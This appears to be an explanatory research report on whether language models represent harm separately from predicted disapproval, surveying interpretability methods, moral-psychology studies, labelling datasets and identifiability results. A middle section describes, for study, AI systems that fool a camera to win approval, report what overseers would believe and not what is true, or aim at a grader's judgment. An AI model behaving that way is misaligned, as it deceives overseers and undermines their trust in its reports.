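# Separating harm from predicted disapproval in the internal representations of language models

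## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and people often write about what they think of one another's conduct. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while processing text to find out what it has learned. One open question in the field is how models represent two properties of an act that usually go together: whether it hurts someone and whether people would condemn it. A model could represent only the harm, only the condemnation, both separately, or a single blend of the two that works well enough for predicting the next word.

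A farmer drains a pond. In one version of the story, the pond feeds the neighbours' well, so the well runs dry, their cattle die and the village is furious. In a second, the cattle still die, but nobody blames the farmer because everyone in the village thinks a man may do what he likes with his own pond. In a third, the pond feeds nothing and nobody uses it, but the village holds it sacred and shuns him. In a fourth, the pond is useless and nobody cares that he drained it.

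| | The village condemns the farmer | The village accepts what the farmer did |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is worse off** | The cattle die and the neighbours are furious | The cattle die and the neighbours shrug |
| **Nobody is worse off** | An unused but sacred pond; the village shuns the farmer | An unused pond that means nothing to anyone |

Most ordinary text belongs in the top left or bottom right cell, because a character or the narrator tends to object when a story has a victim and usually nobody does otherwise. The other two cells hold the rarer dissociating cases, in which a text has harm without disapproval or disapproval without harm. A model that had merged the two properties would therefore make few mistakes on ordinary text, so predicting text well is weak evidence that a model keeps them apart.

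In this report, the harm concept is whatever part of a model's internal state tracks whether an act or event makes someone worse off. Predicted disapproval is whatever part tracks whether some judge would condemn the act.

Whether a story meets with disapproval depends on who is judging it. The village accepts the farmer who killed the cattle, but a crowd worker paid to rate the story might not, and the author might have written it in a tone of cold anger that no villager shares. The same story therefore belongs in different cells for different judges, even though the harm to the cattle is the same. A claim that a model represents disapproval has to specify whose disapproval it means. Anyone building a test also has to decide in advance whether distress counts as harm. If it does, the villagers in the sacred pond story are victims, and the story is no longer an example of disapproval without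 harm.

### Three questions that get run together

Three questions are easily confused: whether a model represents harm and predicted disapproval distinctly, whether a given method can show that it does, and which of the two drives the model's behavior. Answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Suppose a team trains a classifier on a model's internal representations, using ordinary stories labelled harmful or harmless, and it classifies nearly all of them correctly. It would have done almost as well if the model represented only condemnation, because harm and condemnation nearly always occur together in ordinary stories. The high score is therefore consistent with either two separate concepts or one blend. Conversely, a method that finds a single blended concept may have missed a distinction that the model stores in a form the method cannot detect. There are also formal limits on what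 any analysis of correlated data can recover.

Recovering information from a model's internal states does not show that the model's behavior depends on it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. They could recover the nesting depth fairly well from the networks' internal states, with a correlation of about 0.67 between estimate and truth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the part of the state that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the one link from a closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. The deleted part does seem to help compute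 where that link points, so the networks appear to use it even though they don't need it.

Researchers might be able to read easily from a model's internal representations who was hurt, even if the model produces the moral verdict "that was wrong" from predicted disapproval alone.

No published study seems to have tested each of these questions on the same model using all four combinations of harm and predicted disapproval. The nearest work crosses related concepts, such as moral and non-moral norms.

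### The tools

A language model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers call these vectors activations or hidden states. They also call them the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Part of that output comes from attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. By the last word of a pond story, the vector may carry information about the farmer, the dead cattle and the shrugging neighbours, all added together in the same numbers.

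A **direction** is a vector in the same space along which, researchers suppose, some concept varies. The dot product *w · h* measures how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *w*. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that have the property, average them over texts that lack it, and subtract. For harm, this method can also pick up disapproval. If the texts in the first set all describe dead cattle and furious neighbours, and those in the second all describe useless ponds and indifference, the difference includes everything that separates the two sets, the neighbours' anger as well as the harm.

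A **linear probe** learns its direction from labelled examples. The researcher keeps the model frozen, trains a simple classifier on its activations for, say, a thousand stories marked harmful or harmless, and then tests the classifier on new stories. The usual score is accuracy or AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful story above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance level. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate probing as weak evidence about causes. A high score shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, and sometimes the probe has merely learned the task itself.

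Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that takes an activation vector *x* and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, *a* is the list of weights, and the second term pushes most of those weights to zero. The dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each entry is an SAE feature. Anthropic (2024), in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, extracted millions of them from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, among them one that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and another that is active on gushing compliments.

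People name features after the SAE is trained, by looking at the texts on which each one is active. A feature that is active on scenes of cruelty could be tracking the injury, the reader's likely outrage, or the word "cruel". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) also point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that an SAE's features don't capture whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

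SAEs can also be used to check whether a probe and a model rely on the same features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and broke it down into SAE features. They ranked the features once by how heavily the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for features picked at random. The probe worked even though it relied largely on features that had little effect on the model's answer, and the same could easily be true of a probe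 for harm.

**Concept erasure** edits the activations to suppress one concept while changing everything else as little as possible. The goal is usually linear guardedness, which means that after the edit no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats this as the central notion of linear erasure. The standard tool is *LEACE* (2023), a formula that removes the covariance between the activations and the concept label while changing the activations as little as it can. A researcher fits it on labelled texts and can then apply it to unlabelled ones. With the pond stories, a researcher would erase the village's disapproval and test whether a probe can still tell the dead cattle from the useless pond. If harm disappears along with disapproval, the model might have had only one concept, or the labels might have overlapped so much that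 the eraser removed both.

**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the output. In the survey's example, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenter scrambles the words "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" collapses, then copies activations from the intact run into the scrambled one, a single layer and token at a time. The copies that bring "Seattle" back show where the intact run carried the fact. Experiments on moral verdicts often use minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the few words that change the property under test. Liga and colleagues start from prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may be more likely to complete with "justified" or with "wrong", and copy the output of individual attention heads from one version of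 a pair into the other to see whether the relative probabilities of those words change. Ablation, a cruder related method, sets a component's output to zero or to its average.

**Steering** means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs (*h* + α*v*) and observing how the output changes. When Anthropic turned the Golden Gate Bridge feature up far enough, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Steering with a direction that mixes harm and disapproval would also change a moral verdict, and the change would look much the same as one from a pure harm direction.

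### Why researchers ask

Part of the motivation is the hope that AI systems might come to have good aims without anyone designing those aims in detail. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this hope in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth first imagines a simulation of some people down to the last molecule. It contains everything there is to know about what those people value, but nobody could point to the values in it, so the hard part, on this view, is locating them. But neural networks trained only to predict often form simple representations of some concepts, such as "tree", perhaps as a single neuron or a direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a clump of atoms that matters at a distance and drops the rest, so any efficient predictor would tend to form it.

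If human values get a simple representation in the same way, later training on human feedback could use that representation instead of building one from nothing. Wentworth put the chance of such a representation at about 70 percent. He later added that the things people care about (trees, cars, other people) are much more likely to be natural abstractions than the values themselves, a distinction he said people usually miss.

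Wentworth gave the next step much worse odds. Feedback is only a proxy for what people value, so it has to be good enough to single out those values but too noisy for the system to work out how the feedback came about and model that instead. He conceded that meeting both conditions may be impossible, and put the chance of training meeting them at 10 to 20 percent even if the representation exists. Overall, he thought alignment by this path had roughly a 10 percent chance of succeeding at first and perhaps 5 percent over a longer period.

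A reader objected in the comments that a system that predicts people very well will also have concepts of what people *say* about values, one for each group with its own way of talking. If the feedback consists of what people say, these concepts will match it better than the values do, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be the best match. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where the 10 to 20 percent came from. The reader tentatively suggested finding these concepts, which may be easier to identify, and temporarily removing them so that training has to settle on something else. In this report's terms, that means erasing the representation of predicted disapproval and keeping the representation of harm.

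It seems to me a mistake to treat this objection as a detail of one essay.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a sharper form of the same difficulty. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as one that protects the diamond. So the designers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

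Two different reporters can pass that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, so it reports what a person should believe. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. The two give the same answers on the easy cases and differ only when someone fools the camera, so training does not evidently favour the translator. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

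Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the translator. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives a counterexample to each main family of ideas. One family would penalize any reporter whose workings help to predict what people will believe. A human simulator would escape this penalty if it were scrambled so that nobody could reuse its parts. These are worst-case arguments, so they don't establish what ordinary training tends to produce.

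A harm concept relates to predicted disapproval roughly as the translator relates to the simulator, with one difference. The people watching the vault have the facts wrong, so a better camera would help them. The villagers who shrug at the dead cattle already know exactly what happened, so more information may not make them disapprove.

The practical concern is whether a model behaves well because it expects a judge to approve (evaluator-modeling) or because the outcome is good (value-tracking). As long as the judge approves of good outcomes and nothing else, both kinds of model act alike, so we can't distinguish them by their behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to detect models that aim at their grader's judgments.

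## Whether people and their texts keep harm and disapproval apart

If the people who label a probe's training texts can't separate "this hurt someone" from "I object to this", the probe can't learn the difference from their labels. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how well people separate the two.

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, thought that even young children can distinguish harm from disapproval. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) sets out his theory before testing it. According to this theory, children sort events by their consequences for other people. Hitting and stealing are moral violations because they hurt somebody, and children say they would be wrong even in another country or if adults allowed them. Wearing jeans to a school that requires a uniform is a conventional violation, which children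 also call wrong, but not at a school with different rules. Acts that mainly affect the person who does them are that person's own business. Researchers got the same result with textbook examples in several non-Western countries and in an Amish-Mennonite community in the United States.

If Turiel is right, labellers should find it fairly easy to separate harm from disapproval. The uniform story has disapproval without harm, and people already treat it as a different sort of wrong. But the theory also implies that people who see no victim in an act won't say it is wrong everywhere. Haidt and colleagues looked for people who see no victim but still say the act is wrong everywhere.

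### Harmless acts that people condemn

They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12, with richer and poorer groups of equal size in each city. They read each person short stories about acts chosen to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't go. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story read only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. After each story they asked, among other things, whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the listener, whether somebody should stop or punish the actor, and whether the act would be a bad custom in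 a country where people did it.

| Story (percent of adults) | Would be bothered | Named a victim, including the actor | Would stop or punish | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 20 | 34 | 35 |
| Promise | 37 | 34 | 20 | 42 |
| Dog | 72 | 33 | 45 | 36 |
| Kissing | 68 | 59 | 64 | 45 |
| Chicken | 79 | 45 | 64 | 64 |

The study by Haidt and colleagues is probably the best evidence that ordinary people can report harm and disapproval separately. In Philadelphia, college students wanted to stop or punish the actor in 19 percent of cases and poorer adults in 63 percent, but the two groups named victims at similar rates, 28 and 34 percent. Across all six adult groups, class had a large effect on condemnation, but neither city nor class had a significant effect on perceived harm. If seeing harm were just another way of disapproving, the groups that condemned more should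 have named clearly more victims.

Haidt and colleagues then kept only the answers in which a person had said both that nobody was hurt and that the act would be bothersome. Of these answers, 16 percent from the students and 78 percent from the poorer Philadelphians favored stopping or punishing the act. This filter also drops the stories that didn't bother the listener, so it doesn't isolate the effect of harm. Still, many people said in the same interview that nobody was hurt and that the act should be stopped or punished.

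They also counted how often a person's answer about harm matched their answer about whether the act was wrong everywhere. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the two matched 56 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Answers about whether the act bothered the person matched the answers about wrongness 70 percent of the time. Among the students and the richer Philadelphia children, who were mostly permissive, the harm answers matched more often, 66 percent of the time compared with 55 percent for being bothered. So how closely harm labels follow disapproval depends a good deal on who labels the acts.

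The answer also depends on which question is used to measure disapproval. When a boy in another of the stories broke his school's uniform rule, 60 percent of adults would have stopped or punished him, but only 17 percent thought the act wrong in every country. The same act would therefore appear strongly condemned in a dataset that records punishment but barely condemned in one that records universal wrongness.

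### Whether the acts were harmless to the people judging them

In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues used a story meant to rule out every appeal to harm. In it, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, have sex once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 percent of participants said this was OK. After an interviewer answered each mention of harm by pointing back to the story, 32 percent did. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as a sign that the verdict comes from a flash of disgust, with reasons supplied later if at all.

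Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students found it quite believable that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average). They did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

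Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 more students in roughly the way Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen chose, at some point, a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they were dumbfounded by Haidt's criteria. But all 21 also said they couldn't believe that nothing bad would follow. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students involved said they had felt pressured, or thought they were required, to answer as if harm were impossible.

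The samples are small, and the students gave their verdicts before anyone asked what they believed, so some of the doubts may have been rationalizations. Of the seven students who did not disapprove, five also couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. This matters more for labelling than the dispute about dumbfounding does, because even with this story some people expected harm without disapproving.

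Some students also objected that the act *could* have harmed the pair, and a harmless outcome in the story doesn't remove that objection. Royzman and colleagues compare this to condemning a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. A label for harm therefore has to specify whether risk counts. In this report, the drunk driver's case counts as disapproval without harm because nobody ends up worse off.

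### Which comes first

In five studies reported in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs. Thinking about such wrongs brought harm and suffering to mind, apparently without much deliberate reasoning. Schein and Gray made this part of a general theory in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017). In their account, people have a template of wrongdoing in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, and the better an act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. When an act already feels wrong but has no obvious victim, people tend to infer one.

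On this account, people with different values disagree mainly about who can be hurt. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) describes perceived harm as built from the same elements everywhere, including intention, causation and suffering, which culture then shapes. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) reports twelve studies of who people assume is especially vulnerable. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the rival theory's categories did. The possible victims fell into four clusters: the environment, the powerful, people treated as outsiders, and the divine. If the divine can be a victim, the villagers with the sacred pond may sincerely report that the farmer harmed someone. Similarly, a few of the adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed named the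 dead mother's spirit, or the flag itself, as a victim.

The rival theory, moral foundations theory, holds that loyalty, authority and sanctity are moral concerns in their own right, alongside care and fairness. (*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), discussed in a later section, looks for these categories inside models.) Its supporters can point to emotions, since people tend to get angry when they watch someone hurt another person but disgusted by violations of purity (Young and Saxe, 2011). They can also point to work by Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa which, according to the abstract in National Affairs' *Out of Bounds*, found that religious and politically conservative people were more committed to judging "harmless" taboo violations impermissible, and that a difference in concern for others' welfare did not explain their resistance to weighing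 outcomes.

Defenders of the harm-based account have answers to both. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reviews the literature on purity and concludes that researchers define it so poorly and measure it so inconsistently that it can't explain much. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed data on people who say they would oppose something, such as genetically modified food, whatever its consequences. These people's judgments were slightly more sensitive to consequences than other people's, and perceived harm predicted the judgments more directly than disgust did.

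Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admire the account's simplicity but doubt that it can explain several known features of moral judgment. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) agree that perceiving other minds is central to morality, but object that the theory makes harm part of what "immoral" means. This second objection seems to me the more important one here. If feeling that an act is wrong can lead people to perceive a victim, both theories predict a high correlation between perceived harm and condemnation, so the correlation can't show which causes the other. Gray and Schein reply that harm was always a matter of perception, so a psychologist's opinion that eating the dog hurts nobody doesn't settle whether the people judging the act perceive harm in it.

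Someone can build a dataset without deciding what morality is, because both sides accept that people often report harm in stories even when an experimenter has tried to remove it.

### What happens to the labels

Suppose a researcher wants stories that are condemned but harmless, and asks crowd workers to rate each story for both. In the table above, the two milder stories (flag and promise) bothered under half of the adults, and an average of 27 percent named a victim. The three disgusting stories bothered most adults, and an average of 46 percent named a victim. Keeping only the stories that most people call harmless would exclude the kissing story, one of the two that people most wanted to stop or punish. Five stories are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, filtering by the workers' harm ratings leaves mostly mild offences in the "harmless but condemned" group and labels the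 strongly condemned acts harmful. A probe trained on those labels would score well partly by measuring how much people object.

The word "harm" makes this worse because it can imply blame. Niemi and Young (2016) point out that calling an event harm, in the sense of abuse, bullying or prejudice, usually depends on identifying an offender and a victim. A worker with that sense in mind may say that nobody was harmed when a tree falls on a hiker, since there is nobody to blame. So workers can miss harm when nobody is to blame, as well as report harm that didn't happen when somebody is.

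It helps to ask people who is worse off, and how, rather than only whether anyone is. Adults in the 1993 study named a victim in 38 percent of cases, but most of those victims were the actors themselves, who might feel guilty or fall ill. They named somebody else in only 13 percent of cases. With these more detailed answers, a researcher can later use a fixed rule to exclude those that name only spirits or the actor's guilt. This won't remove the problem entirely, because people who disapprove may also be more inclined to predict that the actor will fall ill.

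### Social Chemistry 101

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is the largest public dataset that comes close to separating harm from disapproval. It is built from about 104,000 one-sentence situations. Most are the titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest are headlines from the Dear Abby advice column and sentences from simple everyday stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and then annotated the rules along twelve dimensions, five of which matter here.

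- **Moral foundation** records which concerns a rule involves. One option is Care/Harm, meaning the prevention or infliction of pain or suffering.
- **Social judgment** runs from very bad to very good. Workers record the judgment the rule expresses, even if they disagree with it.
- **Expected agreement** is the share of people who would probably agree, from under 1 percent to over 90 percent.
- **Cultural pressure** is how strongly the worker feels that family, friends or society push for or against the action.
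- **Legality** is whether the action is legal where the worker lives.

Social judgment and expected agreement together come close to predicted disapproval, since they record a verdict and how many people would share it. The dataset has no equally good label for harm. Care/Harm marks a topic, so a rule praising care for the elderly and a rule against punching people can both receive it. Comparing Care/Harm with social judgment would therefore show how often rules about suffering are prohibitions, not how often people disapprove of harmful acts. Forbes and colleagues do not report a correlation between harm and disapproval labels, and no later measurement from this dataset has been found.

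To compare disapproval with pressure, Forbes and colleagues multiplied each judgment (from −2 to 2) by expected agreement (0 to 4) and plotted the product against cultural pressure. Most of the data lie along a line from bad actions that people feel pressure to avoid to good actions that they feel pressure to do. The exceptions are morally charged actions that are left to the individual and morally neutral ones that people feel strong pressure about. The plot is offered as an illustration, with no quantitative claim, but it suggests that even two measures of disapproval can differ for the same action.

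The instructions also mix harm with disapproval. They illustrate "very bad" with slashing tires and destroying someone's phone, and strong pressure against an action with intentionally harming an animal. Workers who learned the scales from these examples had harm in mind when rating disapproval.

The labels are also weak evidence of what people would think. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency on the 400 rules that 50 people had each labelled for expected agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.032. Alpha can be low when nearly everyone uses the same few answers, so this result may overstate the inconsistency. But most of the other rules were labelled by only one worker each, and all the workers lived in the United States, so a label for what "people"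 would think is usually one US resident's guess.

### Where ordinary text separates them

Nobody seems to have measured how often harm and disapproval occur together in the text that models learn from. The premise that they nearly always do is plausible for stories about how people treat each other, but too strong for text in general, because much writing describes suffering that is nobody's fault. Even Social Chemistry 101, which draws heavily on moral quarrels, includes a headline about a man with breast cancer and a confession from someone who couldn't save their mother.

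Five kinds of text supply dissociating cases.

Many texts about accidents and illness describe harm without disapproval. But illness has no wrongdoer, so a model could handle the texts about it with a single blended concept, something like "a person did damage", and never represent harm by itself. Accidents that somebody causes are more useful, though they separate harm from disapproval less cleanly. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mental states* that moral judgments range from those that depend entirely on the wrongdoer's intent to those that hardly depend on it, so some people will condemn an honest mistake.

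In **accepted or legal harms**, someone still causes the harm intentionally. Workers on Social Chemistry 101 wrote that wanting to take back a wedding invitation is reasonable if the guest is no longer a friend. The model answer in the instructions for a similar situation is that being excluded from a wedding is devastating. The guest is worse off even though the host is within their rights. Evictions, redundancies and lost lawsuits are much the same.

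In stories about **secret harms**, no character objects because none of them knows about the harm. The reader and the author do know, so these texts separate harm from the characters' disapproval but not from the reader's.

Most examples of disapproval without harm come from etiquette and taboo. Rules about uniforms and table manners are safer examples than taboos about incest or dead pets because fewer people will imagine a victim when they are broken, but breaking them also draws weaker disapproval.

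**Changed norms** are the closest ordinary text comes to keeping an act the same and changing who judges it. Earlier writers described child labour or the beating of servants without complaint, and condemned private sexual acts between consenting adults that many later readers accept. What people count as harm has changed too. Niemi and Young discuss the psychologist Nick Haslam's worry about "concept creep", in which people apply words such as abuse and bullying to more and more cases. An earlier writer and a modern one may therefore disagree about whether there was a victim, as well as about whether anyone did wrong.

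## What correlated data can and cannot identify

Ordinary stories may not be enough to tell whether a model represents who is worse off or who disapproves, even if both are labeled perfectly. This is a question of identifiability, which means whether the data and our assumptions fix a single answer or leave several that fit equally well.

An invented example shows how the problem arises. Harm is present in half of all texts, disapproval is present in half of all texts, and the two disagree in 2 percent. Ten thousand texts then divide like this:

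| | Disapproval | No disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | 4,900 | 100 |
| **No harm** | 100 | 4,900 |

When two yes-or-no properties are each present half the time, their correlation is one minus twice the rate at which they disagree. An illustrative disagreement rate of 2 percent gives a correlation of 0.96.

A "harm" probe that detects only disapproval classifies 9,800 of these 10,000 texts correctly, and its accuracy and AUROC are both 0.98. It is wrong on all 200 texts where harm and disapproval differ, but a researcher who looks only at the overall score would think the probe is excellent. A test set of 400 texts would contain about eight such cases, too few to show much.

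The labelling errors described in the last section could remove even this small difference. If workers label half of the 200 dissociating cases by their disapproval, the disapproval probe and a perfect harm probe each match the labels on 9,900 texts. If workers mislabel more than half of these cases, the disapproval probe scores higher.

### Why looking for independent factors fails

A researcher who distrusts the labels might leave them out and have a program find the underlying factors in the data. The program could describe each text by whether someone is worse off and whether the village condemns the act. It could also replace the second factor with whether the village's verdict matches the harm. The two descriptions contain the same information, because each can be worked out from the other.

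Many programs of this kind search for statistically independent factors. Harm and disapproval are far from independent, but oddness is exactly independent of harm, because the verdict is odd in 2 percent of harmful texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. Oddness is also exactly independent of disapproval. A program that searches for independent factors would therefore not select harm and disapproval, the description a person would choose, and its criterion would not favor either of the other two descriptions over the other.

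In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on simple images to test what happens in practice. Most were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from the list. Training keeps the numbers close to a fixed distribution in which they are independent. Researchers hope that each number will come to represent one factor, such as an object's size. A representation with this property is called disentangled.

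The researchers correlated two factors, such as an object's size and the angle of view, and then scored how hard they were to separate in the list of numbers. At the strongest correlation, the score for size and angle was 0.38, compared with about 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. It fell to 0.13 at the weakest correlation and 0.08 with none. In the strongly correlated cases, one number typically changed as size and angle rose together, and another changed with the smaller differences between them. The equivalent for the pond stories would be one number for how bad a story is overall and another for whether the harm is greater than the disapproval.

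These models had mixed the two factors without losing either. Using only 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues converted the mixed numbers back into size and angle well enough to reduce the score from 0.38 to 0.17. So a researcher who finds no single number for harm inside a model can't conclude that the model has lost the distinction between harm and disapproval.

Träuble and colleagues also proved that a model of this type must mix correlated factors to fit the data as well as possible. In the invented example, a model that gave harm and disapproval one independent number each would generate all four kinds of text equally often, so half of its texts would be dissociating cases, although the true share is 2 percent. The proof assumes that the model's own factors have a fixed independent distribution and that a smooth, reversible function connects them to the true factors. Language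 models have no such built-in distribution, so the proof doesn't show that they mix harm with disapproval. It does suggest that tools that impose independence on a language model's activations could mix the two.

The assumption still fails when both factors are labeled. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two factors are correlated, no representation can hold each of them completely in its own part while keeping the parts independent. In the invented example, harm and disapproval each carry one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and they share about 0.86 bits. If one part of the representation holds harm completely, an independent second part can hold at most about 0.14 bits about disapproval.

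### Why correct labels can still give a mixed probe

The same paper has a small regression example that applies directly to probes. Two correlated factors each produce one noisy measurement, and the task is to estimate the factors from the measurements. At a correlation of 0.8, the best linear estimate of a factor weights its own measurement by 0.81 and the other by 0.14. The other measurement partly makes up for the noise in the factor's own measurement. These estimates explain 91.9 percent of the variation when the correlation stays at 0.8, but only 87.6 percent when the factors are uncorrelated.

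Putting a correlation of 0.96 into the same formula, with the same amount of noise, gives weights of 0.62 and 0.33. The estimates then explain about 94 percent of the variation in correlated data and 69 percent in uncorrelated data. So even if a language model stored harm and disapproval separately, a probe trained on ordinary stories with correct harm labels could take a third of its weight from disapproval. Nothing has gone wrong in the training, since this really is the best way to guess harm in stories like those. (Kumar and colleagues proved a related result about probes, which the section on concept erasure takes up.)

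Funke and colleagues tried two remedies. The first forced the two parts of the representation to be independent, and its estimates explained 69.8 percent of the variation in the correlated data and 65 percent in the uncorrelated data. The second, their own proposal, was conditional independence, which requires the two parts to be independent among cases that have the same value of one factor, and again among cases that have the same value of the other. Its estimates explained 90.9 percent of the variation in both.

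In the invented example, a researcher would look only at the 5,000 harmful texts. Within that group, the part of the representation assigned to harm should not help predict the part assigned to disapproval. If the "harm" part were tracking disapproval instead, both parts would change together on the 100 texts in which nobody objects, so each would help predict the other. The check depends entirely on having those 100 texts and on their being labelled correctly. The version that Funke and colleagues used on images also requires that the factors come in categories and that someone decide beforehand which correlations to ignore.

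### Searching for a concept by its logic

A different way to avoid unreliable labels is to search for a concept by the logical rules it must obey. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this for truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with the answer "No" (*x*⁻). It collects the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves make less difference. It then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability *p* of being true, and chooses the probe that minimizes

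[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident that one of the two is false, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything.

The method is trained without correct answers, yet it averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2 percent. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy its consistency rules.

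*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions perfectly. Let *h* be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and let the probe give *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term becomes [*h* − *h*]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

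If the questions are about whether the farmer's act was harmful, *h* could be whether the village is furious, or whether the story has an even number of words. A second theorem applies to any probe and any classifier. On each question where the two disagree, each of the probe's two probabilities is replaced with one minus its value. The new probe gives the classifier's answers and has the same loss as the original, at least under a slightly corrected version of the loss formula.

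The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which features the method finds. They also tested two standard techniques that do not use the consistency rules. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

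In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, received film reviews in prompts that each ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. PCA, k-means and contrast-consistent search all fell to chance accuracy, 50 percent, on whether the review was positive. PCA and k-means had instead learned to distinguish the prompts by their final word. Contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

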